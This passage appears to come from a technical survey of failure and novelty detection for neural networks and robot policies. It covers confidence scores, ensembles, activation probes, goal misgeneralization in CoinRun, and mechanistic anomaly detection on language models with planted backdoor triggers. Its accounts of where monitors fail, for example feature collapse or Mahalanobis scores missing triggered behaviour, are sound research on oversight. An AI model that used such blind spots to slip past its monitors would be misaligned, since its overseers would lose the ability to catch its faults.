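Outputs did not always move towards the constant. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced larger activations than normal digits, and outputs farther from the constant. When a network estimated people's ages from photographs, its outputs moved towards the constant if the photographs were blurred but away from it if they were speckled with noise. The network predicted higher ages for the speckled faces, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it treated the rough texture as wrinkles.

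A designer can use a network's drift toward a constant prediction by choosing what the network predicts. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the points for each option in a ten-class task, where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. For a network that makes no use of the image, the best prediction for any class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. This is below the 0 for abstaining, so a network that falls back on the constant abstains. The trained network abstained increasingly often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier given the same task never abstained, because its constant prediction is still a choice among classes.

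### When to expect each pattern

The two results come from different ways of moving inputs away from the training data. Hein and colleagues made the input larger, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed its content through rotation, blur, noise or a different artistic style. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, accept both results and attribute the difference to the setting. They expect outputs to grow without limit when a network has few inputs, no normalisation layers and an unbounded output, and to approach a constant when it has many inputs and layers that limit the size of its activations.

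*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) supports part of this account. A layer norm rescales a layer's activations to a standard spread. The paper proves that in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error, a single layer norm keeps the expected output bounded for every input. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. Small networks behaved the same way in the paper's experiments.

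A bounded output can still be overconfident, since logits of (10, 5, 0) already give the top class a probability of 0.99. Kang and colleagues saw outputs drift towards a constant both with and without normalisation layers, so normalisation cannot be the whole cause.

An operator should worry most about overconfidence when a broken sensor can feed huge numbers into an unnormalised ReLU network. Fog, blur or darkness will often lower confidence. New objects that resemble a known class are a separate danger, because they activate the features the network has learned. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, describes a classifier of surgical instruments that gave its "grasper" label an average probability of 79% on familiar images and 94% on images from an unfamiliar collection. On that collection, output-based scores had an average AUROC of 0.337, which is worse than chance, so reversing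 them would have given better results.

Even a drift towards the constant prediction is a warning only if that prediction looks unusual. If 98% of the training examples belong to one class, the constant prediction assigns that class a probability of 98%, which looks confident. A robot policy trained to output a single steering angle by minimising squared error would drift towards the average angle, which doesn't indicate uncertainty.

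### Disagreement between networks

Engineers use deep ensembles to try to isolate the epistemic part of a network's uncertainty. They train several networks on the same task, each from different random starting weights and sometimes on a different sample of the data. The networks should agree where the data settles the answer but may disagree elsewhere. For classifiers, a standard measure of disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

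For the pillar in case D, if every network gives each route a probability of one half, the average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. If half the networks are certain of left and the other half of right, the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each individual prediction has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit.

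Dropout offers a cheaper approximation. During training, it switches off randomly chosen units at each step. In Monte Carlo dropout, engineers keep doing this after training and run the same input through the network T times. The variance of the outputs ŷ₁, …, ŷ_T serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty:

(1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − ((1/T) Σ ŷₜ)²

Two runs with outputs of 4 and 6 have a variance of 1, which is the mean of their squares (26) minus the square of their mean (25). Only one network needs training, but its variants share most of their weights, so their outputs may barely differ.

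Ensembles can also agree on a wrong answer. Rocha and colleagues trained ensembles on a synthetic wave pattern, then tested them far from the training data. A model with the right mathematical rule could work out the answers at 56.3% of the distant test points from the training data alone, but the ensembles were confidently wrong on those points. Networks with the same architecture tend to extend a pattern in similar ways, and measuring their disagreement cannot detect errors they share.

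### Uncertainty about future reward

Many reinforcement-learning agents learn from rewards by estimating a value, Q(s, a), which is the total future reward expected from taking action a in state s, usually with later rewards counting for less. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) used uncertainty about this value as a warning score in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

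Their ensembles shared two hidden layers of 64 units, followed by ten separate output heads that each estimated the value. In some versions each head learned from a random 70% of the data, and in others from all of it. Some also added the output of a fixed, untrained network to each head, which helps keep the heads different where there is no data. The uncertainty score was the variance of the ten estimates. For comparison, the researchers built a dropout version and ran it 40 or 80 times per input.

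One test used a grid of 12 by 4 squares with two rooms and two passages between them. The agent lost 1 point for every step except the one that reached the goal, which earned 100, so a goal ten steps away is worth 91 points if later rewards count in full. Ten heads that all estimate 91 have a variance of 0, but if five estimate 91 and five estimate 41, the variance is 625. During training, the agent always started in the five leftmost columns and the goal was in the five rightmost. The researchers then moved the starting area to the right and the goal area to the left, one column at a time. In a second test, they trained a simulated moon lander with its landing pad at the upper left, then moved the pad towards the lower right in five stages.

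The threshold is the average uncertainty on the training data plus one standard deviation. If the uncertainties followed a bell curve, this would flag about 16% of familiar states, which is a lot for a robot that must stop at each alarm.

Detection was measured by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of new states caught, and has a maximum of 1. On the grid, the ensembles' F1 ranged from 0.674 for the smallest change to 0.958 for the largest one in the comparison, and on the lander it reached 0.903. The dropout versions ranged from 0.020 to 0.738 on the grid and from 0.280 to 0.484 on the lander, with no clear relation to the size of the change. As the changes to the grid grew, the ensemble's uncertainty rose and the agent's reward fell. The dropout version's uncertainty dropped sharply between the second and third changes, although the reward was still falling.

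Sedlmeier and colleagues counted every state from a changed layout as new. But after the first shift, four of the five starting columns and four of the five goal columns were the same as in training, so 64% of the combinations could have appeared during training. This may partly explain the low score for the smallest change. Because of how the states were labelled, F1 measured how well the score detected a changed layout, and only the comparison with reward relates to failure. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, compared several detectors for reinforcement-learning agents and found it hard to separate harmless novelty from unsafe novelty.

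### Two good routes and a confident mistake

At the pillar, the maximum probability is only 0.5 and the margin is 0, so a monitor that uses either of these, or entropy, would raise a false alarm. An ensemble avoids the false alarm if each network has learned that both routes are good. Measuring uncertainty about value also avoids it, because left and right lead to the same reward and the heads should agree.

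Energy doesn't raise the alarm at the pillar either. Suppose the logits for left, right and stop are (5, 5, 0) at the pillar and (5, 0, 0) in an open aisle with one obvious direction. The energy is −5.70 at the pillar and −5.01 in the aisle, so the pillar looks slightly safer.

In image classification, the counterpart is a familiar image near the boundary between two classes. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that such an image can be mistaken for a new kind of object because its maximum probability is low. But an image usually has only one right label, and a classifier that gives two labels similar probabilities is often wrong. So an alarm may be justified here, even though it is useless at the pillar.

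The failure in case B, where the parcel has moved, is harder to detect. If the policy gives driving past the parcel a probability of 99% and there is only one alternative, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, which is too low for any reasonable threshold to catch. An ensemble helps only if some of its networks learned to look for the parcel. If all of them learned to drive to the end of the aisle, their disagreement is zero.

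*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) gives a geometric reason why confident errors are hard to see in the output. The image classifier ViT-B/16 describes each image by 768 features before it computes the logits. The maximum probability is a single number, so at any given point it responds to small changes in one direction of this space and stays almost unchanged along the 767 perpendicular directions. Evidence of an error may lie in those directions, which is the main argument for looking at the features as well.

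### Finding errors and finding new classes

Feature-based scores measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. Whether they beat output scores depends on what the detector is supposed to flag. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50, trained in different ways on the photograph collection ImageNet. The table gives the AUROCs of three detectors on separate tasks. GRAM scores an image by how its features at many layers vary together.

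| Score | Wrong answers vs right answers, familiar classes | New classes vs right answers | New classes vs wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

A researcher who wants to detect novelty will prefer GRAM, because it gives familiar images similar scores whether the classifier gets them right or wrong. At the standard ResNet-50's accuracy of 76%, the last two columns combine to about 0.85 for maximum probability, 0.88 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.90 for GRAM. The similar scores also mean that GRAM is no better than guessing at finding errors on familiar images.

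The last column of the table doesn't matter to an operator who only wants to know when the classifier will fail. Every answer on a new class is wrong, so new classes and ordinary errors both deserve an alarm, and mistaking one for the other does no harm. In the other two columns, maximum probability does better than the other two scores. *VOLTA* (2026) describes the same trade-off in its review of earlier work, where many methods that detected new classes better than softmax scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

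Shin and Kim looked for errors on images of known classes under changed conditions, such as blur, drawings and unusually difficult photographs. The table shows average AUROCs over 77 test sets for three networks. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features are from the centre of a class, allowing for how they normally vary together.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
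| Maximum probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| CANARY, their combined score | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

Energy is clearly worse than maximum probability on all three networks. The pillar example suggests that this is because energy barely changes when two classes compete, and competition between classes often precedes an error.

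The Mahalanobis distance performs worse than guessing on one network and respectably on another. *CORE* (2026) found the same instability in detecting new classes, where feature-based scores varied most between convolutional networks and transformers and output scores varied least. The training method also matters. In experiments by Krumpl and colleagues, the pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either the network or the detector alone. An operator who picks a detector from a published ranking may therefore get worse results than expected if their own network was trained differently.

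Adding feature distance to an output score can make error detection worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested how well different scores identified its 708 errors on 10,000 test images. Maximum probability and entropy each had an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for distance to the centre of the predicted class. A combination of all three, fitted on 1,000 labelled images, reached only 0.881. The study used only one network and a deliberately simple distance measure, and the test included no unusual images.

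CANARY avoids most of this damage. It discards the main directions in which the features vary, because Shin and Kim found that these mostly repeat what the maximum probability already contains. It then measures how far the image is, in the remaining directions, from correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and combines this distance, at a small weight, with the maximum probability. Across five networks, it matched or beat maximum probability by AUROC in 379 of 385 tests, and was worse by at most 0.0002 in the other six. The average gains in the table are small, between 0.001 and 0.009. CANARY also misses errors when an image's features are entirely typical of the wrong class, because the distance is then small and the confidence high.

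## Unfamiliar patterns in internal activations

A network computes each layer's activations from those of earlier layers, so it cannot recover information about the input once it has discarded it. ViT-B/16, for example, typically condenses 150,528 pixel values into 768 features and outputs one label. The features omit some details of the picture but contain much more information than the label. Two photographs that both get the label "truck" with a probability of 90% may have very different features, but a monitor that reads only the output cannot tell them apart.

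Training determines which details of an input a network's features preserve. A network that has learned to ignore lighting produces similar features for images of a bright warehouse and a dim one, so an unfamiliarity score computed from those features may raise fewer false alarms than one computed from pixels. But training can also remove details that later turn out to matter.

### Measuring how unusual the features are

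The simplest activation signals need only features recorded during normal operation, with no examples of failure. To use the Mahalanobis distance, engineers compute the mean μₖ of the features φ(x) for each class k. They also compute a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together around those means. The score of a new input is its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

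minₖ (φ(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μₖ)

Suppose there is one class and two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8, so when one feature is high the other usually is too. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both about 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.4 and 40. The second is much larger because 2 and −2 are an unusual combination, though neither value is unusual for its own feature. If the features follow a bell curve, about 11% of familiar inputs have a Mahalanobis distance at least as large as the first point's, and only about two in a billion have one at least as large as the second's.

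The formula treats every class as a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that many image classifiers violate this assumption because the length of the feature vector varies far more than it should, both within classes and between them. Inputs with short feature vectors then get low scores whether or not they are familiar. Black or single-colour images tend to produce weak activations, so the monitor accepts them. For one classifier, the score missed at least 10% of the images in 14 of 17 sets of simple artificial images. Density models had a similar problem with plain images.

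The remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing anything. All 17 sets then passed. Müller and Hein tested 44 classifiers on five collections of new images, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. Normalising helped 41 of the classifiers and reduced the average share of new images missed from 42.5% to 34.9%. Nearest neighbours missed 48.9% and maximum probability missed 52.7%. These figures only cover spotting new images. Krumpl and colleagues found maximum probability better for spotting errors on familiar classes.

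Nearest-neighbour search makes no assumption about how familiar features are distributed. The method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) stores the normalised features of the training images and scores a new image by its distance to the k-th closest. If familiar features form a ring around an empty centre, a new point at the centre has a Mahalanobis distance of zero from the mean, but its nearest neighbour is one radius away. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training example. The monitor has to keep all the training features, but approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of them.

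Random network distillation replaces the stored examples with two networks. Engineers give the target network g random weights and never train it. They then train a predictor u to copy the target's K outputs on familiar data, and use the remaining error as the score:

(1/K) Σ (uᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x))²

For example, suppose the target is 2x₁ + 3x₂ and the predictor starts as x₁ + x₂. If x₂ is 0 in all the training data, training corrects the first weight to 2 but never changes the second, because that weight has no effect on the training error. The predictor ends as 2x₁ + x₂. Its squared error is 0 at (5, 0), 4 at (5, 1) and 16 at (5, 2), so the error grows as the input moves away from the training data.

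Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, when the networks are infinitely wide, half the error of a predictor with K outputs has the same probability distribution as the variance among K + 1 separately trained networks of the same architecture. A predictor with nine outputs is thus equivalent to an ensemble of ten. The method can match the ensemble without using the correct answers the ensemble trains on because, in this limit, the ensemble's variance depends only on the inputs. Disagreement in such an ensemble therefore measures only novelty. Real networks have finite width and learn different features for different tasks, so the match is only approximate.

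Deep SVDD and random network distillation provide a signal based on activations only if they receive the policy's internal features as input. Trinh and colleagues applied Deep SVDD to an agent's hidden layers, and Römer and colleagues applied random network distillation to a policy's features.

### Feature collapse

All of these scores fail if the network gives a new input the same features as a familiar one, a problem called feature collapse. If a network computes φ(x₁, x₂) = x₁, the inputs (3, 0) and (3, 9) have identical features, and no distance measure on those features can separate them. Collapse is a natural result of training, which rewards a network only for separating inputs that need different answers. This is why the dogs in the experiment by Li and colleagues went largely undetected.

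Some training methods try to prevent collapse by making the network roughly preserve distances. A gradient penalty raises the training loss when the output responds too weakly or too strongly to small changes in the input. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer's weights can stretch distances, and it works best in residual networks, whose layers compute x + g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most c, with c below 1, two inputs a distance d apart are at least (1 − c)d apart after the layer, so the layer cannot map them to the same point.

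The guarantee is weak in deep networks. With c = 0.5, ten layers are guaranteed to preserve only 0.5¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of the original distance. The guarantee also does not cover layers that reduce the number of values, since a linear layer that turns 3,072 numbers into 768 must ignore at least 2,304 directions. Finally, it preserves distances between pixel values, which in the warehouse example were larger for brighter lights than for a moved parcel.

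Both methods change how the network is trained, so the many operators who use a network someone else trained cannot use them. Müller and Hein note that Gaussian mixtures fitted to features have worked on small image collections with such training, but that attempts to use them on already trained, large-scale classifiers have failed.

### Learning from labelled failures

A novelty score gives equal weight to every departure from normal features. A supervised probe, a small model trained on the features of both successful and failed rollouts, can learn which departures come before failure. However, someone has to collect and label the failures, and the probe may miss kinds of failure that are not in its training data. Researchers also train such probes to detect false answers from language models.

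*SAFE* (2025) applies this idea to vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and can attempt many tasks. These policies may succeed in 80–90% of rollouts on tasks they were trained for and 30–60% on new ones, so an alarm on every new task would stop many rollouts that would have succeeded.

The probe reads the features of the policy's last layer, just before the policy converts them into actions. A network with one or two layers turns the features at each step into a number between 0 and 1, and the warning score is the sum of these numbers so far. Training raises the sum on failed rollouts and lowers it on successful ones. Each rollout only has to be labeled as a success or failure, without marking when things went wrong. A second version uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps. The probe takes less than a millisecond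 per step, under 1% of the time two of the tested policies need to compute an action.

The researchers tested three kinds of policy in simulation and one on a real robot arm, each time keeping some tasks out of the probe's training. In one simulator, rollouts ended at success, so failed rollouts were always longer and a detector could have identified them perfectly just by counting steps. To prevent this, they compared rollouts of the same task at the same step. The table gives the average AUROCs.

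| Score | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real robot, seen tasks | Real robot, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, summed scores | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.868 | 0.642 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.823 | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.587 |
| Nearest neighbours (by angle) | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.802 | 0.595 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.674 | 0.755 | 0.539 |
| Random network distillation | 0.746 | 0.659 | 0.620 | 0.458 |
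| Least likely action token | 0.558 | 0.616 | 0.537 | 0.486 |

The last row is an output score, available for only two of the simulated policies, and it did little better than guessing. The three distance-based rows are stronger than ordinary novelty scores because those methods also used the failed rollouts. For example, the nearest-neighbour score was the distance to successful rollouts minus the distance to failed ones. The comparison is therefore between ways of using the same labels, and does not show how much the labels helped. On seen tasks in simulation, a trained probe was hardly better than nearest neighbours, but it did better on unseen tasks.

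In a plot of one simulated policy's features, failed rollouts from different tasks ended up in the same region. This policy usually failed by moving the arm into strange positions outside the camera's view, which looks much the same in any task. On the real robot, failures were more varied and the plot showed no clear separation. The researchers calibrated the alarm threshold on successes from seen tasks, but on three of the five benchmarks the false alarm rate on unseen tasks was above the target.

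### Deciding before the first movement

*Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) uses activations to decide whether a robot should attempt a task. Its monitor reads the vision-language backbone, the part of the policy that processes images and text, and leaves the backbone's weights unchanged. It takes 768 visual features and 960 text features from the first observation, normalises and joins them, and compresses them into a 64-number vector. The monitor then scores the observation by the Mahalanobis distance from this vector to the nearest of three clusters fitted to successful rollouts. A small classifier, trained on the outcomes of other rollouts, turns this score into one of three decisions.

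If the decision is "act", the robot starts immediately. If it is "abstain", the robot does not move. If it is "think", the backbone describes the scene and suggests intermediate goals. The system adds this text to the instruction and recomputes the score, and the robot acts only if the new score falls in the familiar range.

Izzo and colleagues had no natural examples for "think", so they made some by mixing the features of successful and failed rollouts in random proportions. Their formula favours extreme proportions, and about 41% of the mixtures are at least 90% success or 90% failure. This affects their comparison of designs, which averages F1 over the three decisions. With one policy, the joint distance scored 85.8%, visual features alone 84.3% and text alone 54.8%. A classifier trained directly on the joined features scored only 62.3%, mainly because it recognised just 10.5% of the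 "think" cases. It was accurate on the other two decisions, so its low score is weak evidence against ordinary probes.

When the choice was only between acting and abstaining, the method had an AUROC of 0.922 on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, compared with 0.822 for SAFE. On versions of these tasks with altered objects, positions, instructions or surroundings, the method had an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.895 for SAFE.

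Deciding whether to abstain was easy in some of the altered versions. When the objects had moved or the task had changed, the smaller of the two policies succeeded in only 2 of 240 episodes without the monitor. With the monitor, the robot abstained in 236, which is hardly better than always abstaining. The unaltered long tasks are more informative. In those, the robot abstained in 12 of 30 episodes, and 10 of those 12 would have failed. On a real robot arm, 34 of 40 abstentions prevented a failure, and the success rate with unfamiliar distracting objects rose from 36.7% to 50%.

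The monitor adds about half a second before the first action, or 1.6 seconds if the system has to reason. The monitor decides before the robot moves, so it cannot react to later problems, such as a slipping wheel or a person moving the parcel.

### Right answers for unusual reasons

A network's input and output can both look normal even when its internal computation is unusual. An image classifier may label an image "aeroplane" because it has detected wings, or because an attacker trained it to output that label whenever a small checkerboard appears. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to tell such cases apart. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, a research agenda, defines the aim as flagging outputs that a model produces "for unusual reasons", compared with its behaviour on trusted inputs. The monitor only has to detect that the mechanism differs from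 the usual one, not explain it.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it named Bob. The anomaly detectors were given only easy questions that named Alice, then had to distinguish Alice prompts from Bob prompts on hard questions.

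In the original version of the test, a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was not Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore gave each character 16 names and tested the detector on names absent from its training data. With this change, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, the model they used for this comparison, did no better on any task except modular addition, and often did much worse. It worked well on modular addition even though the model had barely learned to behave differently for Bob. This suggests that the score reflected who was named in the prompt more than how the model reached its answer.

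With the extra names, the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B. Results varied widely between tasks. Across all detectors, the average AUROC on arithmetic tasks was between 0.86 and 0.97 in both models. But Llama had also learned Bob's faulty rules for judging city populations and the sentiment of texts, and the detectors averaged only 0.494 on the population task and 0.528 on the sentiment task.

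More elaborate activation scores did not solve this, because they mostly made the same distinctions. Across tasks and layers, the results of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of a nearest-neighbour method and at 0.99 with those of a method that counts previously unseen features. All of them depended on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* called the results of these experiments discouraging and said the work was being given lower priority.

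Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, had more success with a different method. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how the loss on each input changes. For a new input, the loss measures how far the altered model departs from the original model's answer, so the correct answer isn't needed. The same changes should affect inputs that depend on the same mechanism. Suppose four altered versions of a model have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on a trusted input. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with it and looks normal, while one with losses of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0 and looks suspicious. An input's score is its average correlation with all trusted inputs, and a low score flags the input as suspicious.

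Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with planted triggers. When the trigger was a fixed phrase that the model had learned well, both methods worked, with AUROCs of 0.943 for the Mahalanobis distance and 1.000 for theirs. In a harder test, the model responded with hostility if a user's biography implied they were a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.554, while their method scored 0.982. These behaviours were planted in models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to faults that arise on their own.

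The method provides an output-side signal, not an activation signal, because it depends on the model's weights and losses. It is also much slower than reading activations because it requires many model runs and repeated gradient computations. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation monitor that uses little compute, then applying the slower method only to the inputs that the monitor flags. The operator also needs trusted inputs on which the model is known to reason normally, and normal reasoning is harder to establish than a correct answer.

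An unusual mechanism can still produce a right answer, as Bob's faulty rule sometimes does. The Mahalanobis distance detected Bob slightly better in those cases than when the rule gave a wrong answer (0.828 against 0.790 for Mistral). An operator who suspects a hidden trigger would want alarms in both cases, but one who only wants to know whether the answer is wrong would count alarms on right answers as false.

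### Do activations combine the strengths of both sides?

The argument for using activations is that they reflect both the scene and the system's response to it. In principle, one probe could react to a strange object and to a policy that has no clear plan for handling it. The results for SAFE partly support this, since scores from the policy's features clearly beat the probabilities of its action tokens. Activations can also reflect how capable a particular policy is. Izzo and colleagues fitted their monitor separately to a weaker and a stronger policy. When objects were moved or tasks changed, the robot abstained in 236 of 240 episodes with the weaker policy and 195 of 240 with the stronger one. An input-side score would have been the same for both policies.

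The main objection is that a probe may learn to recognise features of its training tasks instead of signs of failure. If a robot usually fails with cups and succeeds with drawers, a probe that recognises cups will look accurate until someone introduces a new task. SAFE's simulated tasks did differ in difficulty, with success rates from 43% to 88% on one simulated robot. With one policy, the probe flagged 40% of failures after the first step, when the robot had hardly moved. A score that early mostly reflects the starting scene and the instruction. It may be useful, since some starting positions are harder, but the probe may also just be recognising a difficult task.

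The real-robot experiment rules out the simplest form of this shortcut. Each of its 13 tasks had 30 successes and 30 failures, so recognising the task could not help the probe predict the outcome. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.868 on seen tasks, so it must have picked up something about how those rollouts went. But its AUROC fell to 0.642 on unseen tasks, so much of what it learned was specific to the seen ones.

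The Mahalanobis distance can degrade even more when the task changes. In one of the simulators, the researchers held out a single task for each robot, so recognising the task could not help there either. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.884 on seen tasks to 0.528 on unseen tasks, while SAFE's fell only from 0.895 to 0.848. Training on varied failures therefore seems to make a probe less sensitive to some task details that are unrelated to failure.

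## Changes the network does not represent

More training data cannot help a probe detect a change that feature collapse has removed from the network's features. How often this happens is less clear, because networks often keep information that does not affect their outputs.

### The argument and its premises

Let g(x) stand for the features that a policy computes from an observation x. The argument against relying on these features has three premises:

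1. A detector that reads only g(x) must give two observations the same score if g maps both to the same features.
2. Training for reward need not preserve details that never affected the reward during training.
3. Some of those details matter later, when conditions change.

If all three hold, some failures produce no warning in the features or in anything computed from them, including the action probabilities.

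The premise about equal features is a matter of logic, but large networks may rarely produce exactly equal features. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that language models map different prompts to different hidden states, so that someone with the hidden states could in principle recover the prompt. In practice, then, the argument needs a graded version. If a detector's score s changes by at most L for each unit of change in the features, then

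|s(g(x)) − s(g(x′))| ≤ L ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

A change that moves the features by 0.01 moves the score by at most 0.01L. A detector with a very large L might still catch the change, but it would also react to every other small variation unless its designers knew which variation to amplify.

The argument also applies only from the layer at which the information disappears. Earlier layers may still contain it, and the observation always does.

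### A network with two inputs

A toy version of case B, the moved parcel, shows how training can leave a detail out. Suppose the warehouse robot's policy receives two distances in metres, x₁ to the end of the aisle and x₂ to the parcel. It computes one feature, h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and drives forward until h reaches 0. Training adjusts the weights until h equals the distance left to drive.

During training the parcel is always at the end of the aisle, so x₁ = x₂, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly. Because the inputs are equal, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them keeps its random starting value. Weights that start at (0.9, −0.1) end at (1, 0), and the network's output then does not depend on the parcel.

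Now someone puts the parcel 4 metres away in a 10-metre aisle, so the observation is (10, 4).

| Starting weights | Final weights | h at the start | Where the robot stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, −0.1) | (1, 0) | 10 | End of the aisle, 6 m past the parcel |
| (0.4, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.5) | 7 | 3 m past the parcel |
| (−0.1, 0.9) | (0, 1) | 4 | At the parcel |

All three values of h also occurred in training, when the parcel was 10, 7 or 4 metres away, so no detector that reads only h can distinguish the two failures from the success. An input-side monitor can distinguish them, because the nearest training observation to (10, 4) is (7, 7), about 4.2 metres away.

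Real networks have many features, and training need not remove the unused ones. Suppose this network also computes 0.01(x₁ − x₂) but does not use it to choose an action. That feature is 0 throughout training and 0.06 in the new scene. The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation against normal variation, so it would flag this change if nothing else affected the feature. But if patterns on the walls normally made the feature vary by 1 in either direction, 0.06 would go unnoticed.

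Trained agents can also vary by chance, much as networks do with different starting weights. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that an agent's seeming preference for shape over colour came from the arbitrary colour channel through which it detected its goal. Agents that differ only in their random seed can do equally well in training and then behave differently in new conditions.

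### Goal misgeneralization and CoinRun

The robot that drives past its parcel is an example of goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines this as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in new conditions because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or acts at random. Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the designers specified the reward perfectly, if a substitute goal was correlated with the real one in training.

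Researchers can show that an agent has the wrong goal, and has not just lost its skills, by scoring it on the goal they suspect it learned instead. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this for a game in which a mouse collects keys to open chests. The levels used for this test have at most three reachable chests, so a mouse that carries more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake.

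Goal misgeneralization is difficult for output-side monitors to detect because the behaviour looks purposeful. Langosco and colleagues illustrated this by testing whether an agent's path on a grid was better explained by pursuit of some goal or by a fixed rule that reacts only to the neighbouring square. Paths to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as paths to its actual position. The probability was 0.0674 for an agent that wandered at random until it happened on a memorised route. A monitor that looks for aimless behaviour would therefore catch the wandering agent but miss the one with the wrong goal.

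Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The researchers trained it on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, so it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

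An agent that runs to the right will still hit many coins on the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that chose at random between moving right and two diagonal moves to the right collected it in 55.50%. The researchers think the agent's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding hazards.

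Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels. The toy network shows why so few may be enough. One trip with the parcel 4 metres away in a 10-metre aisle adds the equation 10w₁ + 4w₂ = 4. Together with w₁ + w₂ = 1, it has only one solution, the correct weights (0, 1).

### When the CoinRun agent asks for help

Designers who do not know in advance which detail to vary might still hope that the agent will ask for help when that detail changes. Trinh and colleagues tested this in CoinRun. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train one agent on levels with the coin at the far right, and they trained a second agent, the expert, on levels with randomly placed coins. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The expert chose the action at each step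 where the first agent's warning score crossed the threshold.

Five scores measured the agent's confidence: the highest probability and highest logit in its action distribution, the probability and logit of the action it took, and the distribution's entropy. The thresholds for each score were percentiles of its values on the training levels. A threshold that flagged 20% of training steps also flagged very nearly 20% of steps on the altered levels, where the coin was in the wrong place. It would have flagged more if the agent had been less confident there. Other percentiles gave the same result. Overall, the agent was about as confident on the altered levels as it had been in training.

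The agent collected more coins with each of the five scores than with no help, and the scores did not differ significantly from one another. But the agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. In training, a level ended when the agent reached the coin there, so standing at the wall with no coin was new. It rarely asked when the coin appeared in the middle of a level.

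The researchers also tried Deep SVDD on the raw images and on the features in the agent's second-to-last layer. It was barely better than the action-based scores on the raw images, perhaps because the coin takes up very few pixels compared with the scenery, but it was clearly better on the agent's features.

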